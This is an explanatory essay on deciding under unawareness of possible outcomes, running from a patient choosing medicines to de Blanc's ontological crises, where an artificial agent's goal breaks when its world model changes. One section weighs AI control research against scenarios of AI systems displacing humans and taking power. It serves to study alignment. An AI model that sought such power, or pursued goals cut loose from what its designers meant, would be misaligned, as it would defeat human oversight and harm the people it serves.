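For the patient, the worst known outcome is failure, with utility 0, and the best is success, with utility 1. Grant and Quiggin's decision maker can't put a precise probability on a surprise, but the patient's figure of 0.2 illustrates the effect. If the new medicine might have a bad surprise, we count x as failure, which gives 0.6, and then subtract 1, the distance from failure to success. The result is −0.4, so she would rather fail for certain than take the new medicine. If only good surprises were possible, we would count x as success, which gives 0.8, and then add 1. The result would be 1.8, so she would prefer the new medicine to certain success.

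Making the bad surprise less likely hardly helps. Suppose its probability falls to one in a million and the first four states keep almost the same probabilities as when she ignored surprises. The new medicine then succeeds about 75% of the time and the old one 65%. But the new medicine's expected utility is about 0.75 − 1 = −0.25, so she still prefers certain failure.

No finite u(x) has this effect. Even if u(x) were −1,000, a one-in-a-million chance of it would lower the new medicine's expected utility by only about 0.001. Preferences like these violate the continuity axiom.

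Grant and Quiggin defend this extreme caution as an interpretation of the precautionary principle. A well-known version from the 1998 Wingspread Conference calls for precautions against threats to health or the environment even if scientists have not fully established the causes. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein objected that strong versions of the principle forbid everything, because every activity carries some threat, including regulation, which uses money that could have reduced other risks. Weak versions may only repeat the standard advice to count the value of waiting for more information.

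Grant and Quiggin look for a principle between these two. They distinguish risks that a person can describe and bound from outcomes that she can't foresee. The patient may accept a large chance of failure because she knows what failure is and can weigh it by expected utility. But she should choose an option with no unforeseen outcomes if she has one. A medicine that might surprise her could still be acceptable if she knew that the surprise would be no worse than failure, perhaps because she could stop taking it in time.

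This rule is meant for areas where a surprise can only make things worse, such as poorly understood risks to health or the environment. Scientific research is the opposite case, since people do it partly to find things they did not expect.

They also argue that someone with limited awareness can't work out the best amount of caution. She would have to consider further possibilities to find out whether they were worth considering, and deciding how long to spend on that is the same kind of decision. She needs a rule of thumb, and one that keeps her away from unlimited losses has an obvious appeal.

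Karni and Vierø object that this model builds in an assumption about unforeseen outcomes. Someone who has no idea what a medicine might do has no reason to assume that a surprise would be worse than failure or better than success. In their own model, u(x) can lie anywhere on the decision maker's utility scale. Vierø adds that Grant and Quiggin treat whether a surprise is good or bad as an objective fact, although people may disagree about it.

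The line between no chance of a bad surprise and a tiny one creates a further difficulty. The patient believed that the old medicine's long record ruled out surprises. If she now admits a one-in-a-million chance of a bad surprise from it too, both medicines are in the bottom group, where the old one is worth about −0.35 and the new one −0.25. She therefore switches to the new medicine because of a doubt about the old one that is far too small for her to measure. And if she admits how little anyone can rule out, she will put nearly every act in the bottom group, where the rule no longer protects her from unforeseen outcomes.

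### A range of values

Perhaps the patient should use a set of numbers rather than settle on one. DiGiovanni (2025), in *3. Why impartial altruists should suspend judgment under unawareness*, represents the value of unforeseen possibilities this way. Someone using this method starts with the possibilities she has thought of, plus a catch-all for the rest. She then considers every way of assigning them precise values and probabilities that her evidence allows, and calculates each option's expected value under each assignment. One option is better than another only if its expected value is higher under every assignment.

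Suppose the patient can say only that u(x) is between −1 and 0.8. The new medicine is then worth between 0.40 and 0.76, and the old one is worth 0.67. The new medicine is better only if u(x) is above 0.35, so she can't rank the two.

DiGiovanni calls such options incomparable. They aren't equally good, because if they were, a slight improvement to the old medicine would make it better than the new one, but raising its value to 0.68 still leaves it inside the new one's range.

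Two options can have overlapping ranges and still be comparable. If another medicine were worth 0.62 + 0.2·u(x), its range would run from 0.42 to 0.78 and overlap almost completely with a2's. But it would be better than a2 by 0.02 whatever u(x) is, so she should prefer it.

Incomparability can also make it less useful to know that an option is better than doing nothing. Suppose her cholesterol has an even chance of falling without treatment, so going untreated has a utility of 0.5. The old medicine is certainly better than that, while the new one may be better or worse. She can't rank the new medicine against the old one or against no treatment, so by DiGiovanni's rule she has no reason to prefer the old medicine to the new one.

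Setting u(x) at the middle of the range, −0.1, would make the new medicine worth 0.58, so she would take the old one. DiGiovanni rejects this because it brings back the precision that she had no grounds for. The same objection applies to the ends of the range, though. If the upper limit were 0.3 instead of 0.8, the new medicine would be worth at most 0.66 and she would have to take the old one. He accepts that the exact limits are arbitrary but thinks a single number would be more arbitrary.

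### Why altruists are worse off than the patient

DiGiovanni thinks we can usually be precise enough to choose in everyday decisions. The patient could look up the unexpected effects of earlier medicines of the same kind, and that might put her whole range above or below 0.35. His argument concerns impartial altruists, who care equally about everyone their actions affect, wherever and whenever they live. Nobody has a record of how past actions turned out for all those people.

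Some philosophers think altruists can still choose between actions despite unknown outcomes. Hilary Greaves and William MacAskill, who argue that the far future should dominate many of our choices, doubt that any reasonable set of beliefs allows an expected value as low as 0.001 lives saved per $100 spent on work on the risks of AI. DiGiovanni replies that they underestimate how badly such work could backfire.

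His main reason is that we know so little about the possibilities we haven't thought of. Suppose someone campaigns for the welfare of digital minds, then realises that public sympathy for AI systems could help dangerous ones take power. She should presumably become more pessimistic about the considerations she is still missing, but it is hard to say by how much. To know that, she would need to know how likely she was to think of this problem under each possible set of other considerations. Her sample is also biased, because people notice the considerations that interest them or that their friends discuss. She can't assume that these biases cancel out, since she doesn't know which way they point.

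Dividing the future into finer categories doesn't solve the problem. Each new distinction multiplies the number of categories, and each category still contains possibilities the agent hasn't thought of. She may also know too little about a category to say whether the good in it outweighs the bad.

DiGiovanni illustrates this with AI control, which is research on preventing AI systems from causing harm even if their goals conflict with ours. He considers four kinds of future. In three of them some group settles the values of civilisation for good and then spreads into space, and the fourth is a catch-all. The numbers are deliberately invented:

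| Who settles the values | Change in probability | Value if benevolent humans do well | Value if they do badly |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI systems that have displaced humans | −0.020 | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| relatively benevolent humans | +0.010 | 2.0 | 0.2 |
| relatively malevolent humans | +0.001 | −0.2 | −0.2 |
| anything else | +0.009 | 0 | 0 |
| Net effect of the research | | +0.0058 | −0.0122 |

The research reduces the chance of an AI takeover in both columns. It is good on balance if benevolent humans would use the future much better than the AI systems would, and bad if they would use it worse. The changes in probability are also uncertain, since the research might make a takeover more likely by making AI companies complacent. DiGiovanni concludes that an altruist who can't narrow these ranges should suspend judgement. She then has no reason based on the impartial good for or against doing the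 research, although she may have other kinds of reasons.

The invented numbers show how such a reversal could happen, but not that every reasonable set of beliefs includes both columns, a claim Greaves and MacAskill would deny. The argument is strongest where the catch-all could plausibly outweigh everything else, and an altruist could resist it in a particular case by showing that the catch-all doesn't.

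### Ways to avoid suspending judgement

An altruist who can't tell which prior beliefs about the effects of her actions are correct might, for pragmatic reasons, choose ones that make decisions possible. For instance, she could assume that the difference in value between two actions is usually no larger than the range of good and bad in a single life. Solid evidence that bed nets prevent malaria would still change her estimates a good deal, but a speculative argument about the far future would barely change them if it could as easily support the opposite conclusion.

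If she defends her choice of prior by saying that no evidence picks out one as correct, then someone else is equally free to choose a prior on which remote effects dominate. The assumption makes her decisions easier, but that isn't evidence that her actions have no huge unforeseen effects.

West (2026) argues instead, in *Unawareness as a computational constraint*, that we can estimate how much our unawareness matters. He treats unawareness as a shortage of thinking time. Suppose someone knows that people who give up beef eat more small animals, and that small animals spend more days on factory farms per calorie of meat. She may never have concluded from these two facts that a campaign against beef could increase the total number of days animals spend on factory farms. When somebody points this out, she revises her opinion of the campaign, although she has learnt no new fact.

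Let v be her current estimate of how much better one option is than another. West assumes that she can't predict whether further thought will raise or lower v, because if she could, she should change it now. Let R be the total squared change she expects from unlimited further thought. A standard result in probability, Cantelli's inequality, then limits the chance that she would end up preferring the other option:

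P(reversal) ≤ 1 / (1 + v²/R).

If the patient sets u(x) at 0.5, the new medicine is better by v = 0.03. If she expects further thought to move this estimate by about 0.01 (the square root of R), the chance of a reversal is at most 1/(1 + 9), or 10%. This upper bound rises to 50% if she expects a move of about 0.03, and to 92%, which is too high to help her, if she expects a move of about 0.1.

She can estimate R from how much her opinion has changed so far. West expects the changes to shrink, because people tend to think first of the considerations that matter most to them. A large late change suggests that more may follow, so it raises R. He admits that someone who discovered a decisive new consideration every day would never get a small limit.

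Chess programs already use a similar idea. Stockfish, for example, searches longer if its top-ranked move keeps changing. In one of West's examples, that move changes in the 16th round of search and changes back in the 18th. The search ends after the 20th round because the same move has ranked first for three rounds.

In the comments on West's post, Pedro Afonso objected that chess programs can trust their evaluations because they have learnt from many games, whereas the future may be unlike anything we have seen. West replied that Cantelli's inequality holds for any distribution, but he agreed that some scepticism about estimates of R is warranted. This is a substantial concession because the inequality is only as useful as the estimate. DiGiovanni could also object that the method starts from a single v, since he argues that an altruist has no grounds for one.

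Another commenter, Jim Buhler, asked whether the argument would still hold if a player could not see the opponent's pieces. In ordinary chess, the position and the rules determine every consequence of a move, so a player could in principle find them all by thinking. The patient can't find an unforeseen side effect this way, because nothing she knows about success and failure implies it. West treats such cases as ordinary lack of information, which he thinks standard probability handles well. But standard probability requires a list of possibilities, and the side effect isn't on the patient's list. West's method suits the conservationist who released a moth without thinking about the native plants, but it would not have helped anyone anticipate HIV.

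## Should the utility given before discovery match the one expected after it?

In Karni and Vierø's 2017 model, a patient can value the unknown outcome x at 0.5 and then discover that it is a side effect she values at −1, without violating any axiom. This seems reasonable if she had no idea how bad the effect would be. But if she expected all along to dislike whatever turned up, it is hard to see why she valued x at 0.5 or thought the new medicine was worth taking.

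In *Beyond Uncertainty*, Steele and Stefánsson defend a principle that forbids this combination. They base it on a similar principle about beliefs.

### Deferring to a more aware self

In their example, someone is choosing between a day at the beach and a day at home. She gives a probability of 0.4 to sunny weather, 0.4 to cloudy weather, and 0.2 to some kind of weather she can't think of (in fact, mist). If she expects to consider this other weather more likely once she has thought of it, she should raise the 0.2 now, because her later self will be just as rational and well informed, and will be aware of one more possibility.

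Steele and Stefánsson call the general rule Awareness Reflection. If an agent's awareness will grow and nothing else will happen to her, her probability for any proposition should equal the average of the probabilities she might later give it, weighted by how likely she thinks each of them is. This allows large changes. Suppose she now gives sun and cloud 0.4 each, and thinks it equally likely that she will end up giving sun 0.6 and cloud 0.2, or the reverse. Each averages 0.4, so she complies with the rule, even though she is certain to violate reverse Bayesianism by making one three times as probable as the other.

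Preference Awareness Reflection applies the same idea to choices. If she predicts that the only change before some later time will be that she becomes more aware, she should not predict that she will then rank two options differently. Steele and Stefánsson explain in a footnote that "predict" refers to her present expectation of the options' later expected utilities. She may therefore think she will quite likely change her mind, as long as the option she prefers now also has the higher expected utility on average across everything she might come to think.

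### Paying to restrict one's own choice

Someone who violates the principle may be willing to pay to limit her future options. If she prefers the beach now but predicts that she will prefer to stay at home once she learns what the missing weather is, she should pay something to make staying at home impossible.

The patient could be in the same position. Suppose she values x at 0.5, so the new medicine is worth 0.70 and the old one 0.67. She is also certain that when she learns what the unforeseen effect is, she will value it at 0.2. The new medicine will then be worth 0.64, and she will want the old one. By her present values, she would lose 0.03 by switching, so she should be willing to give up as much as 0.03 in utility for a prescription she can't change, which would stop her from acting on what she learns.

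But people can have good reasons to restrict their own later choices. Steele and Stefánsson describe a father who remembers the sleepless nights with his toddlers and has a vasectomy because he expects to want another child later. Like the patient, he pays to stop his later self from choosing, yet he seems rational. They reply that he remembers life with small children more vividly now than he will in future, so he is protecting a better-informed decision from a worse-informed one. Alternatively, he may expect to change radically as he gets older. Neither explanation applies to the patient, because her later self will have the same values and know more.

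This reply is convincing, but it weakens the argument from payment. If the father can pay to bind himself without being irrational, then paying can't be the patient's mistake. Her mistake is overruling someone who is aware of more than she is, and this was the original reason for accepting the principle. The payment shows what the mistake could cost her, but it doesn't give her a separate reason to defer.

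### What this implies for u(x)

Suppose the patient thinks there is a 70% chance that the unforeseen effect is something she will value at 0.8, and a 30% chance that it is something she will value at −1. The expected value is 0.7 × 0.8 + 0.3 × (−1) = 0.26. Could she still value x at 0.5?

Consider two options that yield failure unless something unforeseen happens. If it does, one yields x and the other yields a 40% chance of success. If she values x at 0.5, she now prefers the option with x. But she expects to value the unforeseen effect at 0.26 on average, so she expects the other option to be better after the discovery. By the technical definition, she predicts a reversal. We can construct a comparison like this whenever u(x) differs from the average of her forecasts, so the principle requires

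u(x) = P(v₁)·v₁ + … + P(vₙ)·vₙ

where v₁ to vₙ are the values she might give the unforeseen effect once she knows what it is, and P(v₁) to P(vₙ) are her present probabilities for them.

This formula goes further than *Beyond Uncertainty*, but Steele and Stefánsson adopt it themselves in *Transformative experience, awareness growth and the limits of rational planning* (2022). They derive it from a conditional rule: on the supposition that an agent will give an outcome a certain value after becoming more aware, without changing in any other way, she should give it that value now.

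So u(x) should be 0.26, which is below 0.35, the point at which the new medicine becomes the better choice. The new medicine is worth 0.652 and the old one 0.67, so she should take the old one, even though there is a 70% chance that she will prefer the new one after the discovery. She would gain 0.09 from the new medicine in that case, but lose 0.27 in the other.

The argument from payment supports this formula less directly. A patient with the same forecasts who values x at 0.5 would switch medicines only if the effect turned out to be bad, and she may already agree that she should switch then. If so, she has no reason to pay for an unchangeable prescription. But since her u(x) doesn't match her forecasts, she must disagree with her later self about the value of at least one possible discovery. If she had to choose between that discovery and a familiar prospect whose value lies between her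 present and later valuations of it, she would again want to commit to her choice in advance.

### What she needs to know

The patient can average 0.8 and −1, and compare the result with the value of success, only if all these numbers are on the same scale. Steele and Stefánsson assume a common scale. Karni and Vierø's models provide one by keeping the utilities of the old outcomes fixed. Suppose instead that the traveller's value for Bangkok falls from 0.75 to 0.5 when she hears of a new city, with Amsterdam at 0 and Cardiff at 1. If the new city is worth 0.6 on this scale, it is worth 0.9 on a scale that keeps Amsterdam at 0 and Bangkok at 0.75, so she has no single later value to forecast. The formula therefore depends on invariant risk preferences, meaning that preferences among gambles on the old outcomes stay the same after the discovery. Experiments have not settled whether they do.

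It also assumes that the probability of a surprise won't change when she learns what the surprise is. Suppose she expects to lower it from 0.2 to 0.14 if the effect turns out to be good and raise it to 0.34 if it turns out to be bad. The average is still 0.2, but the bad effect now counts for more. For such cases, Steele and Stefánsson average the product of value and probability:

0.2·u(x) = 0.7 × 0.14 × 0.8 + 0.3 × 0.34 × (−1) = −0.0236

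This gives a u(x) of about −0.12 instead of 0.26.

The most demanding requirement is that the agent can forecast her own later values. Steele and Stefánsson suggest that she look at similar past decisions, and at how people like her who have already made the discovery feel about it. Grant and Quiggin also reason from past surprises, but conclude that environmental surprises are always bad. Steele and Stefánsson prefer narrower comparisons. Someone changing career, for example, might find that such decisions sometimes bring moderately good surprises and sometimes moderately bad ones.

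They concede that their rule may rarely apply, because an agent must have the relevant forecasts in mind. If the patient can say only that u(x) lies between −1 and 0.8, as in DiGiovanni's approach, she has no average to match.

The rule also conflicts with Karni and Vierø's interpretation of u(x) as fear or excitement. A patient who loves surprises might set u(x) at 0.9 while expecting to value what she finds at 0.26. Steele and Stefánsson call this way of valuing the catch-all "a far last resort", because it replaces everything that might happen with her feelings about being surprised. But if she will later look back on the surprise itself with pleasure, that pleasure belongs in her forecasts.

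### The later number remains free

Preference Awareness Reflection concerns only what the patient thinks before the discovery. If she sets u(x) at 0.26 and then finds a side effect she values at −50, she hasn't violated it, even if she had never considered such a low value. The principle also doesn't determine whether −50 is the right value. Two patients could forecast opposite reactions to the same side effect, set u(x) accordingly, and both be right about how they would react.

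The principle doesn't specify which number a patient should change when u(x) differs from the utility she expects after discovery. If she values x at 0.5 but expects a utility of 0.26, she could lower u(x) or raise her forecasts. Steele and Stefánsson's argument for deference suggests that she should usually lower u(x), since the forecasts are about how she will value things when she knows more. But if she has reason to trust her optimism about x, she may conclude that her forecasts were too low.

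If the utility given to unknown outcomes before discovery must match the one expected after it, an agent can't justify caution by saying that these outcomes look neutral now but that she expects to dislike them later. In *Beyond Uncertainty*, Steele and Stefánsson discuss a policy-maker who is considering solar radiation management, a technique for limiting climate change. She would go ahead if she were sure she had foreseen every possible outcome, but she decides against it. To justify this decision, she has to give the unknown outcomes a low utility now, perhaps because earlier technological changes on this scale disrupted natural and social systems in ways nobody foresaw.

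### The value of finding out first

In *Learning the Value of Value Learning*, London and Mohseni (2025) build on this work to ask when an agent should clarify her values before acting. Their answer relies on a similar principle, that her present utility for an option should equal the utility she expects to give it after thinking about it in more detail.

In one example, an arborist and a baker find a rare orange and can either divide it or fight over it. Each thinks the two options are equally good. They then realise there are different ways to divide an orange. The arborist wants the seeds and the baker wants the rind, so one division gives both of them what they want and another gives neither. Dividing the orange had been worth an average of these possibilities, and now they can choose the best one.

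London and Mohseni prove that such refinement has a strictly positive expected value if the agent satisfies their principle, refines one of her best options and is uncertain what she will find. This is because the best part of an option is usually better than the average of its parts. They also cover options the agent hasn't yet thought of, by treating them as parts of a catch-all act.

The patient can't choose which side effect she gets, but she could benefit from waiting until researchers have identified it. With the forecasts above, she has a 70% chance of learning that the effect is worth 0.8, in which case she takes the new medicine, which is then worth 0.76. Otherwise she takes the old one, worth 0.67. Her expected utility is therefore 0.7 × 0.76 + 0.3 × 0.67 = 0.733, compared with 0.67 if she chooses now. Waiting is worth up to 0.063 to her.

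This result assumes the reflection principle, so it can't be used to defend it. A patient who expected to become less satisfied with every option the more she thought about it might prefer not to think. The principle requires her to lower her present values instead.

### When the discovery changes what she cares about

London and Mohseni set aside transformative experiences, which L. A. Paul describes in her 2014 book *Transformative Experience*. Her examples include gaining sight after being blind and having a first child. Paul argues that people can't know beforehand what such an experience is like, and that testimony helps little, so they can't choose rationally in the usual way if what it is like matters to the decision. The experience may also change their preferences.

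Steele and Stefánsson agree that people lack something important before such an experience, but they interpret the lack as limited awareness. A new parent may discover a kind of tiredness that she didn't know existed, in which she can still function reasonably well. She may also realise that her enjoyment of company now depends on how sociable her child is, which she had never considered. On their view, someone deciding whether to have a child can still value these unknowns by asking how a person exactly like her, but more aware, would value them.

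Preference Awareness Reflection applies only when nothing but her awareness changes, so it doesn't apply if her values will change too. Steele and Stefánsson say she might regard her changed self as more enlightened and defer to that self, or as merely different and ignore it. In either case, she should base her present values on what she would think after an enlightening growth in awareness, however unlikely she considers that growth.

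This can reverse a decision. Suppose the new medicine's unforeseen effect is that it makes people placid. The patient expects that she would value this effect at −0.5 if she only learnt about it, but at 0.9 if she experienced it, because she would then be too placid to mind. The new medicine is worth 0.50 using the first number, so she should refuse it, but 0.78 using the second, so she should take it. If the drug produces her later contentment without giving her any new insight, she should use −0.5.

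The two kinds of change are often harder to tell apart. If she no longer ranks lotteries over the old outcomes as she did before, that suggests her values have shifted. But this test could miss some shifts, because a drug could leave those preferences alone and create a craving only for itself. An addict might therefore pass the test even though her high opinion of the drug is the sort she should not have deferred to beforehand.

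The size of the change doesn't settle the question either. Steele and Stefánsson argue that awareness growth alone can change beliefs radically, so they look for "epistemic interferences", such as mind-altering drugs, in the process that changed the beliefs. The same approach works for the placid patient. If she would still oppose the effect given a full description of it, her approval comes from the drug. The approach works less well for parenthood. If Paul is right, no description of parenthood is adequate, and the experience that informs a parent may also change what she wants. She can't find out what she would think with the information alone, because she can't get the information without the experience.

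At that point she has to judge which of her possible later selves is more enlightened, which depends partly on what is worth caring about. In *Beyond Uncertainty*, Steele and Stefánsson say they take an agent's basic values or ends as given. This works for the conservationist, who can judge the moth's damage by an end she already had. It doesn't work for a prospective parent who expects her ends to change, because she is also deciding which ends to judge by.

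## What happens to an artificial agent's goals when its world model changes?

An artificial agent can run into difficulty even if its goal never changes, because the goal refers to things in its model of the world, and that model may change. In *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*, de Blanc (2011) calls this an ontological crisis. An agent's ontology is the set of states and objects it uses to model its world, and the crisis occurs when the agent replaces the ontology in which its designers defined its goal.

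### A goal written in terms of atoms

De Blanc imagines an agent that knows only classical physics and whose goal is to keep a region of space at a particular temperature. Its programmers define temperature by the movement of atoms. Then the agent adopts quantum physics, where atoms are not clearly defined objects, and its new model may not include them at all. The region can still be too hot or too cold, but the utility function no longer refers to anything in the agent's model.

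(In this literature, utility belongs to the states of the agent's model, so a "state" here does the job that an outcome did for the patient choosing a medicine.)

De Blanc thinks an agent would not be very powerful if its programmers kept its ontology fixed. They also can't wait and write the goal in whatever ontology the agent ends up with, because they may not understand one it has learnt for itself. He rejects defining the goal in terms of the agent's inputs, which stay the same when its model changes, because the programmers want to change the world and not a signal that the agent could manipulate.

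An agent's behaviour in an ontological crisis depends on how its program handles the mismatch between its utility function and its new world model. In *Ontological Crisis in Humans*, Wei Dai (2012) describes a robot that collects spare change around its owner's house. Its model contains everyday objects, some school physics and a little psychology. A prankster replaces this model with one based on modern particle physics. The utility function takes a list of objects with shapes and colours as input, so when it gets particles instead, it returns an error and the robot crashes.

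A crash is easy to notice, but *The Value Learning Problem* (Soares, 2015) describes a system that keeps running when its world model changes. Its programmers want it to make diamond, so they train it on examples labelled with the number of carbon atoms bonded to four other carbon atoms. To read these examples, the system uses a tool that finds atoms in its world model. If the system then develops a nuclear model, whose basic objects are protons, neutrons and electrons, the tool may find no carbon atoms in it.

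Suppose the system assigns a probability of 0.999999 to the nuclear model and 0.000001 to the old model, in which atoms are basic. Plan A will fill a warehouse with diamonds if the nuclear model is right and make none otherwise. Plan B will make one diamond if the old model is right and none otherwise. But the tool counts zero diamonds for both plans under the nuclear model. Plan A therefore has an expected utility of 0 and plan B of 0.000001, so the system chooses plan B. The size of the difference doesn't matter, because the unit of utility is arbitrary.

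*Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests* (Soares and Fallenstein, 2014) lists the general problem as an open one and calls it ontology identification. Given a goal in one ontology and a world model, how can we find the things in the model that the goal refers to, and what kinds of model make this possible? The problem can arise before the agent learns anything. If the goal is about atoms and the world model is an arbitrary computer program, we may not know where in the program to look for atoms.

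### New states without values, and old states that disappear

When an agent's world model changes, the new model may contain states to which the agent's goal assigns no value, as when the patient learns of a side effect that wasn't on her list. The new model may also lack states or objects that the goal did assign values to. *Embedded Agency* (2019) describes ontological crises as the second kind of case, in which things we value turn out not to be part of better models.

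Karni and Vierø's models deal only with new states. Their axiom about old outcomes requires the patient to rank lotteries over success and failure as she did before, which she can do only if both are still among the outcomes she considers. Their 2020 theorem allows a discovery to rule out some old states, but the old outcomes must remain, as competing next month is still a possible outcome for the injured athlete.

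One could keep every old outcome on the list and give the obsolete ones probability zero. The axiom would then hold, but it would not help the agent choose, because every outcome the agent could bring about would be new, and the axioms do not fix the utilities of new outcomes. The patient could at least assign a utility to a side effect by comparing it with a chance of success. De Blanc's agent would have to compare a quantum state with a lottery over arrangements of classical atoms, which it can't do without the missing translation.

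A commenter on Dai's post points out that it is much harder to deal with something that turns out not to be real than with something that is only not fundamental. Carbon atoms aren't fundamental, but they still exist as nuclei with six protons and the electrons around them. The aether isn't real, so an agent that had to keep a laboratory at rest relative to it would need a new goal, because no arrangement of particles corresponds to the aether.

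Pärnpuu (2016) similarly argues in *Ontology Identification Problem In Computational Agents* that the term "ontology identification" covers many problems that differ in difficulty and need different methods. One large group concerns granularity, or how finely a model divides up the world. Identifying diamond belongs in this group, and identifying temperature may too.

### De Blanc's map between models

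De Blanc's method gives values to new states by translating them into old ones. He applies it to simple models with a finite number of hidden states. At each step, the agent acts and the model moves to a new state with a probability that depends on the action and the previous state. The agent then receives an observation that depends on the new state.

The translation is a map, φ, which gives each new state a probability distribution over the old ones. If φ(s | t) is the probability it gives to old state s when the new state is t, the new state's utility is

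U₁(t) = φ(s₁ | t)·U₀(s₁) + … + φ(sₙ | t)·U₀(sₙ),

where U₀ is the original utility function. The agent values a new state as it would have valued a lottery over old states.

De Blanc chooses φ on the assumption that both models describe the same reality and so should resemble each other. If the models are identical in structure, φ should match each state with its counterpart, and if they are nearly identical, φ should come close to doing so. The labels on the states should make no difference.

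He makes this precise by requiring each model to simulate the other. To predict what an action will do in the new model, we could translate the current state into the old model with φ, run the old model, and translate the result back with a second map, φ⁻¹, which need not be a true inverse. With a good pair of maps, this gives nearly the same answer as running the new model directly. The new model should also be able to simulate the old one in the same way, and translated states should lead to the same observations.

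De Blanc measures the errors by Kullback–Leibler divergence. This is zero when two probability distributions are identical, and it becomes large when the approximation gives little probability to something that is in fact likely. He looks for the φ and φ⁻¹ that minimise the total:

Σₓ D(T₁ˣ ‖ φ⁻¹T₀ˣφ) + D(A₁ ‖ A₀φ) + Σₓ D(T₀ˣ ‖ φT₁ˣφ⁻¹) + D(A₀ ‖ A₁φ⁻¹).

The tables T₀ˣ and T₁ˣ give the probabilities of moving between states when the agent takes action x in the old and new models, and the tables A₀ and A₁ give the probabilities of observations. (The formula printed in the paper has extra factors in the two observation terms that don't fit the sizes of the tables, so the version here follows the paper's description in words.) Utility doesn't appear in this formula, so the map doesn't depend on the agent's goal.

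### A corridor with an extra square

De Blanc tests the method on an agent that believes it is in a corridor of four squares. It can move left or right, and it stays where it is if it tries to move past an end. It can see whether it is at the left end, at the right end or at neither. Its goal is to stand at the right end. Then it discovers that the corridor has five squares.

Most people would say the agent should still go to the right end. De Blanc allows that it might, at a stretch, go to the square next to the end, since the corridor is longer than expected, but he finds any other answer counterintuitive.

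His program started from random maps and improved them in small steps. It found several maps that it could not improve further this way, and he reports the best result from ten runs. The first four rows below show the published map. The last two rows apply it to his goal and to a second goal that is not in his paper, which is to stand on the square next to the right end.

| | new 1 | new 2 | new 3 | new 4 | new 5 |
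|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| old 1 (left end) | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| old 2 | 0 | 1 | 0.503 | 0 | 0 |
| old 3 | 0 | 0 | 0.496 | 1 | 0 |
| old 4 (right end) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| utility if the goal is old 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| utility if the goal is old 3 | 0 | 0 | 0.496 | 1 | 0 |

The new end squares match the old ones, and each square next to an end matches its old counterpart. The new middle square is about equally similar to both of the old inner squares. This makes no difference for de Blanc's goal, because both old inner squares had a utility of 0, and the agent goes to the right end as it should.

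With the second goal, the middle square gets a utility of 0.496, although nobody had told the agent to value it. The agent would be indifferent between standing there for certain and a gamble that gives a 49.6% chance of standing on the fourth square and otherwise puts it on an end square.

This changes what the agent does. Every action moves it left or right, so it can't stay on an inner square, and the best it can do is step off its target and come back. In the old corridor, both neighbouring squares were worth 0, so it didn't matter which way it stepped. In the new one, if the agent collects utility at every step, alternating between the fourth square and the right end gives it an average of 0.5, while alternating between the fourth square and the middle gives it about 0.75. It now has a reason to avoid the right end.

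Whether this is a mistake depends on what the programmers meant. The old third square was both one step from the right end and two steps from the left end. In the new corridor, the fourth square is one step from the right end, and the middle square is two steps from the left end. If the programmers wanted the agent near the right-hand door, the middle square should be worth 0. If they wanted it exactly two steps from the left-hand door, the middle square should be worth 1 and the fourth square 0. We can't tell which they wanted from the structure of the two models, because it contains no information about why they chose the old third square.

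De Blanc notes that translating a state into the other model and back nearly recovers the original information. This is true of the old squares, since the two inner ones come back as themselves about 85% of the time and the end ones always do. But the new middle square, which has no counterpart in the old model, comes back as itself only 28% of the time and is more likely to return as either of its neighbours.

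### Every new value is an average of old ones

De Blanc's method extends utility to new states by giving each one a definite value, which the economists' axioms don't do. It also doesn't need any old state to appear in the new model, so it addresses both parts of the worry. But because each new utility is an average of old ones, no new state can be better than the best old state or worse than the worst.

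An averaging rule would confine the patient's utility for the side effect to values between 0 and 1. When the side effect was rare, she had reason to go back to the old medicine only if the side effect was much worse than failure. Averaging can never produce a value that low, so the rule would recommend the new medicine even if the side effect were the worst thing that had ever happened to her.

The rule also works poorly when a state splits. Suppose a new model distinguishes mild failures from severe ones, and both behave much more like the old "failure" than like any other old state. The map sends both to "failure", so both get a utility of 0. The patient would usually want to rank them once she knew the difference, but the agent would be indifferent.

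De Blanc's map also has nothing like Karni and Vierø's catch-all outcome. The probabilities for each new state must add up to 1, so the map treats every new state as a mixture of old ones, even if it resembles none of them. An agent with a goal about the aether would still get a utility for every state of its new model, and the method has no way to indicate that nothing in that model corresponds to the aether.

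*Extension & Universality* (2015), an essay on changes of ontology, suggests a different test. An agent should accept a new ontology only if the choices it recommends are still optimal when projected onto the old one. The essay compares this to adding a variable to a statistical model, which is an improvement by the old standard if it reduces the old measure of error. Changing the measure itself may not be an improvement. By the essay's own account, the idea still needs a precise statement. Read literally, the test is too strict, because it would have the athlete reject the discovery that the painkiller could end his career on the grounds that it reversed his choice.

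De Blanc calls his method ad hoc. It works only for a certain class of models and would take too much computation for large ones. He assumes that the agent's sensors, actions and the length of each time step stay the same, and he leaves open how to treat continuous models or larger ones with internal structure. He does not apply the method to the temperature goal.

He also doubts that an agent's uncertainty about which model is correct differs from its uncertainty about which state it is in. Without that distinction, the agent would have a single large model from the beginning, with utilities for only some of its states, and would have to generalise to the rest. States would then no longer disappear, and the remaining problem would resemble the patient's problem of valuing an outcome that her old preferences don't cover.

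### An agent that never gives up its ontology

One objection to the idea of an ontological crisis is that an agent could start with a probability for every model it will ever consider and a utility function that covers all of them. When such an agent learns quantum physics, it only moves probability from some models to others. It never abandons its ontology, so its utility function always applies.

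In de Blanc's plan for a practical agent, the programmer would write a utility function for one ontology, and a program would translate it into all the others before anyone switched the agent on. The programmer would still need a method for doing the translation.

If an agent's models are all of one kind, the programmer doesn't have to translate its goal from one model to another. *Ontology Identification*, an article on the forum LessWrong, describes how such an agent would respond to evidence of quantum physics. The agent has unlimited computing power, aims to make as much diamond as possible, and considers only universes made of classical atoms. No simple universe of that kind would produce the results of quantum experiments. The agent therefore concludes that an enormous computer made of classical atoms is simulating quantum physics and controlling what its camera shows. It then tries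 to make diamond in the universe outside that computer.

This agent's utility function stays well defined, as the objection claims. But the universe it cares about doesn't exist, and its programmers still don't get the diamonds they wanted. According to the article, an agent that gives probability zero to every universe made of quarks behaves exactly like one that believes in such universes but values them all equally. In both cases, only the other universes affect which plan the agent prefers. So the agent with a fixed ontology behaves like Soares's system, which had a better model but couldn't identify any carbon in it.

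A wider range of models avoids the imaginary computer but makes the goal harder to state. If the agent considers every computer program that could predict its observations, some of those programs will describe our universe well. But they may do so in any format, and there is no general rule for finding the diamonds in an arbitrary program. The article suggests a compromise in which the agent's models can still explain any observations but must use a language of causes and categories. The hope is that the best explanation in such a language would already include diamond as a category, though nobody has shown that it would.

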